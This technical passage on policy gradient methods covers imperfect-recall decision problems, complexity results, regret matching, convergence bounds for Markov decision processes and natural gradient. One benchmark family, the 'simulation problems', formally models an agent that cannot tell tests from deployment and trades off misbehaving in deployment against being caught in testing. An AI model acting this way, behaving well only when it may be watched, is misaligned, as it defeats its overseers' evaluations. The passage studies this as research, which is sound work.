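The slope is also zero at c = 0, so always exiting is a stationary point, even though no policy earns less. The slope is positive just above zero, so gradient ascent with small steps moves away from c = 0 unless it starts exactly there. As in the two-partner game, projection halves the change, so a step of size η adds η(20c − 27c²)/2 to c. Here L is about 23, so the theorem allows η = 0.04. With this step size, the ascent from c = 0.001 reaches 0.028 after ten steps and 0.737 after thirty.

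### From decision problems to polynomials and back

The probability of any outcome is the product of the probabilities of the actions and chance events that lead to it. The expected payoff is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the outcome's payoff, so it is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of choices the agent can make in one run.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, also translate in reverse, turning a polynomial with k terms into a decision problem. Chance picks one term, each with probability 1/k, and the agent then makes one choice for every variable in that term, counting repeats. All choices for the same variable belong to one information set. Choosing "left" every time earns k times the term's coefficient, and a single "right" ends the run with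 nothing. For example, the polynomial 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1 has four terms, so the payoffs are 12, 20, −32 and −4. The agent receives the −4 without making any choice because the constant term has no variables.

Applying the same recipe to 10c² − 9c³ gives a different problem from the driver's, in which a coin toss decides whether the agent earns 20 for continuing twice or loses 18 for continuing three times. Both problems have the same objective, so they have the same stationary points.

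*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to information sets with more than two actions. Maximising any polynomial over a product of simplices is therefore equivalent to finding the best policy for some forgetful agent, and either problem can be converted into the other quickly.

Absentmindedness causes the squares and higher powers in the objective. Without it, each information set comes up at most once in a run, and the objective is linear in each distribution when the others are fixed. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) point out in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* that we can then replace the distributions one at a time with single actions without lowering the payoff. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

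### One deviation at a time

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by the consequences that the action itself brings about. A driver who follows this theory and arrives at an exit considers continuing just this once, on the assumption that the policy governs every other exit, past and future. The driver does not know which exit this is, so each possibility counts in proportion to the probability of reaching it:

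| Exit | Probability of reaching it | Payoff if the driver continues here | Payoff if the driver exits here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | c(10 − 9c) | 0 |
| Second | c | 10 − 9c | 0 |
| Third | c² | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 20c − 17c² for continuing and 10c² for exiting. The difference is 20c − 27c², which is the slope of the objective.

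This holds in every problem of this kind. If h runs over the moments in information set I, the partial derivative is

∂U/∂π(a|I) = Σₕ Pr(h) U(h, a),

where Pr(h) is the probability of reaching h and U(h, a) is the expected payoff from taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. Raising an action's probability by a small amount δ changes the agent's behaviour at every moment in the information set. But the probability that it acts differently at two of them is of order δ², which does not affect the slope. Single deviations therefore account for the whole first-order change.

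A policy is a causal decision theory equilibrium if no single deviation, in any information set, raises the expected payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the stationary points. Always exiting is an example. A driver with this policy can only be at the first exit, and continuing once leads to the second exit, where the driver would follow the policy and leave with a payoff of 0. To get the payoff of 10, the driver would have to deviate at both exits.

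Evidential decision theory treats the present choice as evidence about all the choices the agent makes in the same information set. A driver who reasons this way compares c = 0 with using some other c at every exit, and so finds the policy worth 1.83. An evidential equilibrium is always a best policy when there is a single information set, but with several it only guarantees that the agent can't do better by changing the distribution in any one of them alone.

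Tewolde and colleagues give an example that separates the three standards. The agent chooses L, C or R in one information set and X or Y in another. If l, r and x are the probabilities of L, R and X, the objective is 5lrx + r(1 − x).

| Policy | Payoff | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, always X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Always R, always Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
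| L and R equally often, always X | 1.25 | yes | yes | yes |

The first policy is not a local maximum, because moving a small probability δ from C to L and R in equal parts earns 5δ²/4. The slope there is zero because the payoff of 5 requires one L and one R, and a single deviation cannot produce both. The second policy is a strict local maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it from nearby starts.

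### How hard it is to find a good policy

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding the best policy is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it could be used to efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

We can see where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a decision problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or D", each with three variables. The environment picks a clause at random, and the agent has to state a truth value for each of its variables in turn. The agent has one information set per variable, so it knows neither the clause nor its earlier answers. It earns 1 if its answers make the clause true and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy is an assignment of truth values, and its expected payoff is the share of clauses it makes true. A policy with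 an expected payoff of 1 therefore exists if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

Even approximating the best payoff is hard. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of clauses that some assignment satisfies completely from lists where no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that, when payoffs range from 0 to 1, this makes it NP-hard to determine the best payoff to within any constant error below 1/8.

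Stationary points are much easier to find than the best policy. A computer can use the formula for the partial derivatives to calculate the whole gradient in time proportional to the size of the decision tree, with one pass down for the reach probabilities and one pass up for the payoffs. By the convergence theorem, the stationarity gap falls to ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Gradient ascent therefore finds an approximately stationary point in polynomial time at moderate precision.

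Gradient ascent is not efficient at very high precision, because n binary digits of ε take about 4ⁿ steps. The relevant complexity class is continuous local search (CLS). It contains the search problems that translate efficiently into finding a point where a gradient step makes almost no further progress, given a smooth function on a bounded region and a precision written in binary. Such a point always exists, so the only difficulty is finding it. A problem is CLS-complete if it belongs to CLS and every other problem in CLS translates efficiently into it.

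*Imperfect-Recall Games* summarises the results for a single agent as follows:

| Precision | Can some policy earn a given payoff? | Find a stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| ε shrinks polynomially with problem size | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ε shrinks exponentially with problem size | NP-complete | CLS-complete |
| Exact | ∃ℝ-complete | no known classification |

The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Gimbert and colleagues give a short proof of hardness for this class. A system of equations Q₁ = 0, Q₂ = 0, … has a solution exactly when −(Q₁² + Q₂² + …) can reach zero, and this expression is the objective of some forgetful agent.

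CLS-complete problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm, since one would break assumptions that cryptographers rely on. They are also unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would make NP equal to co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) show in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that finding a stationary point is CLS-complete even when the objective is quadratic and there is only one simplex. An agent has such an objective if it chooses twice from a long list of actions without knowing whether it is making the first choice or the second.

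It can be hard to check whether a stationary point is a local maximum, even when the point is known exactly. Suppose an agent chooses twice in one information set between a safe action and n risky ones. The payoff is zero if it chooses the safe action at least once, and −Mᵢⱼ if it chooses risky actions i and j, where M is a symmetric matrix. If y lists the probabilities of the risky actions, the expected payoff is −yᵀMy. Always playing safe, y = 0, is stationary because the gradient is zero there. If some y has a positive expected payoff, so does every scaled-down copy ty, because scaling y by t multiplies the payoff by t². Playing safe is therefore a local maximum exactly when yᵀMy is at least zero for every list y of non-negative numbers. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that testing a matrix for this property is co-NP-complete,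 so no efficient test exists unless P = NP.

### How often gradient ascent finds the best policy

These results describe the worst case, and random problems are often easier. Zheng and colleagues compare projected gradient ascent with a method that certifies the global optimum. The method proves that no policy earns more than t by writing t − U as a sum of squares plus terms that are nonnegative on the product of simplices. A policy that earns exactly t is therefore optimal.

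They generated random polynomials with two to six information sets and three actions in each, 50 polynomials per setting, and ran the ascent from 100 random starts on each polynomial. The average share of starts that reached the certified optimum was between 71% and 88%, depending on the setting, but the share for individual polynomials ranged from about 1% to almost 100%. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent starts all miss the optimum with probability 37%.

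Certification time grows quickly with the degree and the number of information sets. With two information sets, raising the degree from 4 to 16 increased the average time from 0.02 seconds to 28 minutes. At degree 4, problems with nine information sets took 44 minutes.

For larger problems, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* provides a benchmark of 61 decision problems, whose trees range from 86 nodes to about 23 million. They come from three families:

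- In simulation problems, an agent cannot tell tests from real deployment, and misbehaving in a test ends the run.
- In detection problems, an agent searches a network for members of hidden groups and forgets every candidate who turned out not to belong. One version resembles the game Battleship with a player who forgets the misses.
- In random problems, the tree, the information sets and the payoffs are random.

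Even a small simulation problem can have a poor local maximum. Suppose misbehaving in deployment pays 10 and behaving well pays 1. Before deployment there are up to two tests, each of which takes place with probability 4/5 if the agent has reached that stage, and skipping a test leads straight to deployment. If g is the probability of behaving well, the expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

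The maximum value is about 2.43, at g ≈ 0.55. Always misbehaving is a local maximum with value 2, but gradient ascent reaches it only from the 2% of policies with g below 0.021.

Each gradient-based method ran from 12 random starts per problem, and the reported results are medians. A run stopped when its stationarity gap reached one millionth, or after 6,000 steps or four hours (twelve hours for the three largest detection problems). For projected gradient ascent, the results use the best of four step sizes between 0.001 and 1 on each problem. For AMSGrad, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each coordinate, they use the best of 27 settings. The experiments also included regret matching, which has no step size to tune, and a variant called RM+. For comparison, they included Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes.

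| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it achieved the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi never finished on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes or on other problems with more than about 20,000. So for most of the benchmark, the true optimum is unknown and the last column only compares the methods with each other.

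Faster convergence often did not bring a higher value. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged within 23 minutes to a value of 15.87. Projected gradient ascent had not converged when its run ended but had reached 16.20, and RM+ converged to 16.36 after more than three hours.

Gurobi solved six problems in the main results, all from the simulation and detection families, and every gradient-based method matched the optimum on each. On a random problem with 7,000 nodes, however, Gurobi found an optimum of 0.53, while the other methods had medians of 0.49 to 0.50. On another with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi reached 1.00 without finishing, and the others reached 0.92 to 0.95. No payoff in the random problems exceeds 1, so that policy was optimal to two decimal places.

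### A stationary point that is arbitrarily bad

The same study constructs problems where almost every start leads to a very poor policy. For a small ε > 0 and a whole number k, let the objective be

f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, for x between 0 and 1.

The value is ε at x = 0, falls to zero at x = ε^(1/k), and then rises to (1 − ε)²/ε at x = 1. Gradient ascent from any start below ε^(1/k) therefore moves towards x = 0, a local maximum.

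The number ε sets how bad the local maximum is, and k sets what fraction of starting points lead to it. With ε = 0.01, the local maximum is worth 0.01 and the global maximum about 98. Increasing k from 1 to 100 moves the turning point to 0.955, which raises the fraction of starting points that lead to the local maximum from 1% to 95.5%. With small enough ε and large enough k, the loss can be made as large as desired and its probability as close to 1 as desired.

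Expanding the square for ε = 0.01 and k = 100 gives 100x²⁰⁰ − 2x¹⁰⁰ + 0.01. In the corresponding decision problem, the agent earns its large reward only by making the same choice 200 times in a row, and it can lose a little by making it 100 times. An agent that makes this choice with probability 0.9 almost never earns the reward, so the slope comes mostly from the loss. Most starting points are also nearly stationary. At x = 0.5 the slope is smaller than 10⁻²⁷ in magnitude, so an algorithm that stops at a gap of one millionth would stop immediately.

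### Regret matching

Regret matching uses past gradients to set its step length. For each action in an information set, it keeps a running total of regret. At every step, it adds to this total the action's partial derivative minus the average partial derivative under the current distribution. It then makes each action's next probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. RM+ differs only in resetting negative totals to zero after every step.

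For the absentminded driver, RM+ started at c = 0.1 with zero totals goes through c = 1, 0.18, 0.37, 0.54, 0.68, 0.739 and 0.741. The last of these matches the best value of c to three decimal places. Gradient ascent with η = 0.04 has only reached 0.51 after seven steps.

After the first step, only one action has positive regret, so it receives all the probability and the policy jumps to c = 1. The driver recovers because the slope at c = 1 points back towards exiting. Regret matching does not always recover. Tewolde and colleagues give the example 16x²(1 − x)², which has its maximum of 1 at x = 1/2 and is zero at both ends. Regret matching jumps to one of the ends from any start strictly between 0 and 1, other than 1/2. The slope there is zero, so it stays at the lowest possible value, while gradient ascent with small steps finds the maximum. On other functions, a long first jump helps by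 carrying the policy past a poor local maximum.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that RM+ nevertheless reaches a stationarity gap of ε within a number of steps of order 1/ε⁴. For a single simplex, the argument runs as follows:

- While the gap stays above ε, the sum of the squared totals grows by at least ε² per step, so the totals cannot stay small.
- Larger totals make the steps shorter. Once the totals pass a threshold that depends on L, each step raises the objective by at least the squared gap divided by twice the sum of the totals.
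- The sum of the totals grows no faster than a constant times √T over T steps. If the gap stayed above ε throughout, the objective would eventually rise by at least a constant times ε²√T. The total rise is limited, so T is at most of order 1/ε⁴.

With several simplices, the proof gives the same order if the totals start at a suitable positive level. If they start at zero, as is usual, it gives only 1/ε⁸. Both guarantees are weaker than the 1/ε² for gradient ascent, although RM+ was usually faster on the benchmark. If the totals stay bounded, the guarantee for RM+ improves to 1/ε².

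Plain regret matching has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games in which two players have m actions each and always receive the same payoff. In these games, regret matching needs at least m^(am) steps, for some constant a > 0, to get reasonably close to an equilibrium, even when both players start by choosing all actions with equal probability. A forgetful agent with two information sets has the same objective, so the bound also applies to it.

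The delay comes from negative totals. Suppose an action has a total of −1,000 and then becomes better than the current choice by 1 per step. Regret matching does not try it for another 1,000 steps, whereas RM+, which resets negative totals to zero, tries it after one. In the constructed games, only one action offers an improvement at each stage, and its total is more negative than the previous action's was, so the waits grow from stage to stage. There was little sign of this problem in the benchmark, where plain regret matching achieved the best value as often as RM+ and converged on only four fewer of the 61 problems.

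## A fully observed Markov decision process: when every stationary point is optimal

A forgetful agent can get stuck because it has to use the same action distribution at several different moments. In a Markov decision process, the agent always sees the state and can choose a separate distribution for each state. The objective is still not concave, but every stationary point is then optimal, as long as training reaches the states that matter.

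A process with two rooms shows why both conditions are needed. In the left room, staying earns 0.5 and moving to the right room earns nothing. In the right room, staying earns 1 and moving back earns nothing. Let x be the probability of moving right from the left room and y the probability of staying in the right room, and set γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Value from the left room | Value from the right room | Average |
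|---|---|---|---|
| Always left (x = y = 0) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Halfway (x = y = 1/2) | 3.625 | 3.875 | 3.75 |
| Always right (x = y = 1) | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Suppose each run starts in either room with equal probability, so that the objective is the average. The halfway policy is worse than both of the policies it lies between, so the objective is far from concave. Even so, starting from always left, raising y to 1 while x stays at 0 lifts the average to 7.5, and then raising x to 1 lifts it to 9.5. Projected gradient ascent takes a similar route, leaving x at 0 until y passes 19/27 (about 0.70), where moving right becomes better than staying.

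### The performance difference lemma

The proof that such a route always exists rests on an exact formula for the difference in value between two policies, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let V and A be the value function and advantages of an old policy π. Let V′ be the value function of a new policy π′, and d′ its discounted state visitation distribution from the starting state s₀. Then

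V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

To prove it, follow the new policy from s₀ through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, collecting rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The sum of the terms γᵗ(γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) over all t collapses to −V(s₀), because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. Adding this sum to the discounted rewards gives

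V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) ].

Given the state and action at time t, the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) is Q(sₜ, aₜ), so the expected value of the whole bracket is A(sₜ, aₜ). Grouping the terms of the discounted sum by state gives each state s the weight d′(s)/(1 − γ), which completes the proof.

In the two-room example, let the old policy always choose left and the new one always choose right, starting in the left room. Under the old policy, moving right from the left room has an advantage of 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.95, and the new policy does this once, at the first step. Staying in the right room has an advantage of (1 + 0.9 × 4.5) − 4.5 = 0.55, and the new policy does this at every later step, with a total discounted weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The weighted sum is −0.95 + 9 × 0.55 = 4, which is the difference between the new policy's value of 9 and the old policy's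 value of 5.

The lemma holds for policy changes of any size. It weights the old policy's advantages by the new policy's visits, whereas the gradient weights them by the old policy's visits. Xiao remarks that the formula would be exactly linear in the new policy if the visits did not change.

### Gradient domination, line by line

Training may start from a different distribution over states than the one we care about. Let μ be the starting distribution in training, and let d_μ be the current policy's visits when it starts from μ. For the starting distribution we care about, let V\* and V be the values of an optimal policy π\* and the current policy, and let d\* be the visits of π\*. Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall V\* − V as follows.

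Apply the performance difference lemma with π\* as the new policy:

V\* − V = Σₛ d\*(s) Σₐ π\*(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

An average over actions is at most the largest entry:

V\* − V ≤ Σₛ d\*(s) maxₐ A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The largest advantage in a state is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under the current policy. We can therefore replace d\*(s) by d_μ(s) if we multiply by the largest ratio between them:

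V\* − V ≤ maxₛ [d\*(s)/d_μ(s)] × Σₛ d_μ(s) maxₐ A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The argument needs coverage here, because if the optimal policy visits a state that training never reaches, the ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

The remaining sum is the stationarity gap of the training objective:

V\* − V ≤ maxₛ [d\*(s)/d_μ(s)] × gap(π).

This step requires that the policy can choose its action distribution in each state independently, because the gap equals the sum only if one policy can take the highest-advantage action in every state. If two states had to share a distribution, the gap could be zero even though both states had actions with positive advantage.

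The ratio still depends on the current policy. Since a run is in state s at time 0 with probability μ(s), d_μ(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). Write D for the largest value of d\*(s)/μ(s) over all states. This is the distribution mismatch coefficient, and from here on D always has this meaning. The bound becomes

V\* − V ≤ D × gap(π) / (1 − γ).

This property is called gradient domination. When D is finite, a gap of zero implies a shortfall of zero, so every stationary point is optimal. If μ is uniform, D is at most the number of states and therefore finite.

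In the two-room example, if training starts in each room with equal probability, the policy that always chooses left spends 0.05 of its discounted time in the right room. The gap is 0.05 × 0.55 / 0.1 = 0.275. Starting from the left room, the optimal policy spends 0.9 of its discounted time in the right room, so D = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The bound on the shortfall is therefore 1.8 × 0.275 / 0.1 = 4.95, and the true shortfall is 4.

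### A room that training never reaches

If every run starts in the left room, the always-left policy never visits the right room, so both gradient entries there are zero. In the left room, the gradient points towards staying, which the policy already does, so the policy is stationary. Its value is 5, while the best possible value is 9. D is infinite because the right room has zero starting probability and the optimal policy spends most of its time there.

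The same is true of every policy with x = 0 and y up to 19/27, so these stationary points form a line segment. Gradient ascent also gets stuck when it starts near them. If it starts close to always left, the agent is rarely on the right, so x falls to zero before y has changed much, and the policy then stops changing. In the earlier process that rewards only going right and then up, only one starting policy was stuck.

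The two rooms are a small version of a chain of N states in Bhandari and Russo's *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). The middle states of the chain are costly and the far end is free. When every run begins at the near end, always turning back is a local optimum.

Starting some runs on the right solves the problem, even if we only care about runs that start on the left. One policy is optimal from every starting state, so training from other starts does not conflict with the original aim. This requires a simulator or some other way to place the agent in chosen states. The benefit is small if few runs start on the right. If one run in a hundred does, D rises from 1.8 to 90, and the slope towards staying on the right, measured at the always-left policy, falls from 0.275 to 0.0055.

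### How many steps the proof allows

The general convergence theorem says how quickly the gap shrinks, and gradient domination converts the gap into a shortfall. With |S| states, |A| actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and the step size

η = (1 − γ)³ / (2γ|A|),

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best of the first T policies is within ε of the optimum whenever

T > 64γ|S||A|D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²).

The step size is 1/L for the smoothness constant L of the direct parameterisation. Of the six powers of 1/(1 − γ), three come from L and one from the largest possible total rise. Gradient domination contributes the other two, as well as the square on D, because the number of steps grows with the square of the required precision.

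With exact gradients, the latest policy is always the best so far. Projection treats each state separately, so a step never lowers the average of the old action values in any state. By the performance difference lemma, the new policy is at least as good from every starting state. This holds for steps of any length, so the endless cycle of the two partners cannot occur here. With sampled gradients, a later policy can be worse, so finding a good one requires evaluating the policies along the way.

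With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, D = 10 and ε = 0.1 (1% of the range of possible values), the bound is about 1.15 × 10¹³ steps. A computer that made a million steps per second would need about 133 days to run that many.

An easy process of this size needs far fewer steps than the bound. Suppose the agent never leaves the state it starts in, and one action always earns 1 while the other earns 0. Training starts are uniform over the ten states, and we care only about runs from the first, so D is exactly 10. Each step with η = 1/3,600 raises the probability of the better action by 1/7,200. Starting from 1/2, the ascent comes within 0.1 of the optimum after 3,528 steps, and the bound is over three billion times larger. The objective is linear here, so much larger steps would also work. Like the general theorem, the bound covers the worst case, which includes long chains where progress is slow,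 so it is a poor predictor of how many steps a particular run will take.

Xiao improves the dependence on ε. When the starting distribution in training is also the one we care about, the shortfall after k steps is at most

128|S||A|D² / ((1 − γ)⁵k).

Ten times the precision now costs ten times as many steps, not a hundred. The older proof adds up the squared step lengths and compares the sum with the total rise available at the start, even when the ascent is already near the top and has little left to gain. Xiao applies gradient domination at every step. If δ is the shortfall before a step and δ⁺ the shortfall after it, a large δ⁺ implies a long step, and a long step implies a large rise:

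δ − δ⁺ ≥ c(δ⁺)², with c = (1 − γ)² / (16L|S|D²).

Dividing by δδ⁺ gives 1/δ⁺ − 1/δ ≥ cδ⁺/δ, so each step either cuts the shortfall by more than half or raises its reciprocal by at least c/2. If at least half of the k steps raise the reciprocal by that much, the shortfall is at most 4/(ck). Otherwise it has halved at least k/2 times, which is better still. For the sizes above, the bound drops to about 2.6 × 10¹¹ steps. Xiao credits a different Zhang and coauthors with reaching the same order in 2020 by using the state-action frequencies, in which the objective is linear.

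### One period at a time

Bhandari and Russo explain the absence of poor stationary points in a way that also covers problems with infinitely many states. They compare the long-run objective with a simpler one-period problem, in which the agent chooses a new policy for a single period and then returns to the old one. A policy improvement step solves this problem in every state by picking the action with the highest old action value. Given enough smoothness for gradients to exist, Bhandari and Russo require the following:

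- The set of policies is closed under policy improvement, so that improving any policy in the set gives another policy in the set.
- The one-period problem, weighted by the old policy's visits, has no suboptimal stationary points.
- The starting distribution gives positive probability to every part of the state space that an optimal policy visits.

At the current policy, the long-run and one-period objectives have the same gradient. If the policy is a stationary point of the long-run objective, it is therefore also a stationary point of the one-period objective, and so it maximizes that objective within the policy class. Because the class is closed under policy improvement, no policy outside it does better over one period either. So no action has a positive advantage in any state that affects the objective, and by the performance difference lemma the current policy is optimal.

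A finite Markov decision process meets the first two requirements if the policy can use any distribution over actions in each state. The policy class then contains every policy, and the one-period objective is linear in the action probabilities.

Linear quadratic control meets these conditions with a much smaller set of policies. The state might list the position and speed of a vehicle. The next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the cost is quadratic in both. Improving a linear policy gives another linear policy, and the one-period cost is a convex quadratic function of the policy's coefficients. Fazel and colleagues had already shown in 2018, by direct calculation, that this problem has no poor stationary points. Another example is optimal stopping with threshold policies, such as selling an asset as soon as an offer exceeds a set price.

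A set of policies that contains an optimal one can still have poor local optima when states share parameters. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point is optimal for such a set if the problem has a fixed number of periods, each with its own parameters. Their result also requires that runs can start in any period and that the one-period problem has no suboptimal stationary points when optimal play follows. The proof works backwards, showing that a policy at a stationary point must act optimally in the last period, then in the one before it, and so on to the first. The result applies to an inventory manager who chooses a target stock level for each month.

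### Natural policy gradient

In both parameterisations, the plain gradient in a state is proportional to how often the policy visits that state. With softmax scores, the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, removes this factor by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly a change in the scores alters the policy's action probabilities in the states it visits.

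The cancellation takes only a few lines. Let w(a) be a proposed change to the score of action a in state s, and w̄ the average of these changes under the current policy. The Fisher matrix turns the list w into a list with entries

d(s) π(a|s) (w(a) − w̄).

The entries of the softmax gradient are d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a)/(1 − γ). Setting w(a) = A(s, a)/(1 − γ) makes the two lists equal, because advantages average to zero. Both d(s) and π(a|s) drop out, and the update is

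θ(s, a) → θ(s, a) + ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ).

Other solutions add the same number to all the scores in a state, which does not affect the policy.

The plain softmax gradient and the natural gradient can differ greatly. Suppose the process gives a reward only for going right in state 1 and then up in state 2, and each of these choices has probability 0.01. The plain softmax gradient for going up in state 2 is then about 0.00009, while the natural gradient is 9.9.

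Agarwal and colleagues show that, starting from equal scores, the shortfall after T steps is at most

log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T).

For any η of at least (1 − γ)² log|A|, this is below ε after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. The bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the mismatch coefficient. For the sizes above, the bound is 2,000 steps. With the smallest η that gives this bound, the method needs 67 steps in the easy ten-state process.

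The proof tracks the relative entropy KL(π\* ‖ πₜ), which is the sum of π\*(a|s) log(π\*(a|s)/πₜ(a|s)) over the actions. Let Kₜ be its average over states with weights d\*(s), and let Zₜ(s) be the number that makes the new probabilities in state s add up to one. Substituting the update into the performance difference lemma gives

V\* − Vₜ = [Kₜ − Kₜ₊₁ + Σₛ d\*(s) log Zₜ(s)] / η.

Summing this over T steps, most of the K terms cancel, leaving at most K₀, which is at most log|A| when all actions start equally likely. Each step raises the value, averaged over starting states drawn from d\*, by at least (1 − γ)/η times the log Zₜ sum in the formula. That value can rise by at most 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the log Zₜ terms contribute at most 1/(1 − γ)². Dividing by T bounds the average shortfall, and the last policy is at least as good as the average because no step lowers the value.

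D does not appear because the weights d\* stay fixed throughout and the proof never compares them with the current policy's visits. The method still needs the exact advantages in every reachable state, including those the policy rarely visits. Agarwal and colleagues note that coverage matters again when the advantages are estimated from a finite sample.

Xiao attributes the method's speed to how it measures the length of a step. The method weights the change at each state by the number of visits to that state, which matches the state's weight in the gradient. Applying the same weighting to ordinary squared distance also removes d(s) from the update, so projected ascent follows the action values themselves, and its rate is just as good. If the step size grows by a factor of 1/γ at each iteration, both versions reduce the shortfall geometrically, although the bound then depends on D again.

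| Method | Bound on the number of steps | With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, D = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected ascent (Agarwal and colleagues) | 64γ\|S\|\|A\|D²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 1.15 × 10¹³ |
| Projected ascent (Xiao) | 128\|S\|\|A\|D²/((1 − γ)⁵ε) | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Natural gradient, fixed step size | 2/((1 − γ)²ε) | 2,000 |
| Natural gradient, growing step size | D log(2/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ) | 530 |

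### Without discounting

All of these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. But many problems have no discount, including training language models with one reward at the end of each text. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, from October 2025, extends the theory to γ = 1 for processes in which the total reward is finite under every policy.

The first obstacle is that the value may jump. Suppose staying in a state earns nothing and leaving it costs 1 and ends the process. An agent that never leaves has a value of 0. An agent that leaves with probability z at each step has the value

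−z / (1 − γ(1 − z)).

For z = 0.01, the value is −0.09 when γ = 0.9 and −0.91 when γ = 0.999. When γ = 1, it is −1 for every positive z, because the agent is certain to leave eventually. This makes the value discontinuous at the best policy, so no smoothness constant exists for the full set of policies.

The paper recovers smoothness by keeping away from the boundary, where some action has probability zero. A state is recurrent if a process that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. All policies that give every action a positive probability have the same recurrent states, but these can change when some action's probability drops to zero. Recurrent states contribute no expected reward, because otherwise the total would not be finite. So only visits to transient states need to be counted, and the expected number of these is finite. This expected number replaces d(s)/(1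 − γ) in the gradient and in a version of the performance difference lemma.

Projected ascent then searches only the policies that give every action a probability of at least α. This smaller set is still compact and convex, and on it the objective is L-smooth with

L = 2RC²(C + 1)|A|,

where R bounds the size of the rewards and C is the largest expected number of steps in transient states. If training can start in every state, the ascent approaches the best policy in this smaller set, with a shortfall of order 1/k after k steps.

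A smaller α can let the agent stay in the process longer, but it reduces the guaranteed step size. In a process with a single state, where the agent can either wait or end the process, the agent stays for at most 10 steps on average with α = 0.1 and at most 100 with α = 0.01. For rewards of size at most 1, the formula for L gives 4,400 in the first case and 4,040,000 in the second, so the guaranteed step size shrinks by a factor of about 900.

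If no reward is negative, the value of the best policy in the smaller set approaches the true optimum as α shrinks to 0. With negative rewards, a difference can remain. In the example with the jump, every policy in the smaller set has a value of −1, however small α is, while the policy of never leaving has a value of 0.

The natural policy gradient needs no such limit, because softmax probabilities are always positive. Its shortfall also shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and for nonnegative rewards it converges to the true optimum. The paper compares the methods on two small grid worlds, a 4 × 4 frozen lake and a 3 × 7 cliff walk, with nonnegative rewards and uniform starts. Projected ascent levelled off below the optimum for α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, but got closer with smaller α. The natural gradient converged to the optimum with both fixed and growing step sizes, and was fastest with growing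 ones.

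## A long chain and a softmax policy: tiny gradients far from the optimum

In the two-room process, some poor policies are stationary because training never reaches the right room. Even when a policy reaches every state, its gradient can be too small to use. This happens when a reward lies at the end of a long series of correct choices, or when a softmax policy is almost deterministic.

### A reward at the end of a chain

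Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of states numbered from 0 to H + 1. Every run starts in state 0, which leads to state 1. In each of the states 1 to H, one action moves the agent one state right and the other three move it one state left. Once the agent reaches the last state, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. No other state gives a reward. The discount factor is H/(H + 1).

With H = 10, always moving right has a value of 3.86, while choosing actions at random has a value of about 0.0001. The random policy moves left three times as often as right, so each state added to the chain cuts this policy's value by a factor of about three.

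The gradient shrinks just as fast. In the direct parameterisation, each entry is proportional to the product of how often the policy visits a state and the value of an action there. The policy visits states near the start often, but actions there have almost no value because the agent will probably never reach the end. Near the end, moving right has a high value, but the agent almost never gets that far. The product is therefore of order 3⁻ᴴ all along the chain, apart from factors that grow much more slowly.

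Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every policy that gives each action a positive probability but moves right with probability below 1/4 in every state. If H is large enough, the length of the gradient is at most 3^(−H/4), and the value falls short of the optimum by at least

(H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3ᴴ.

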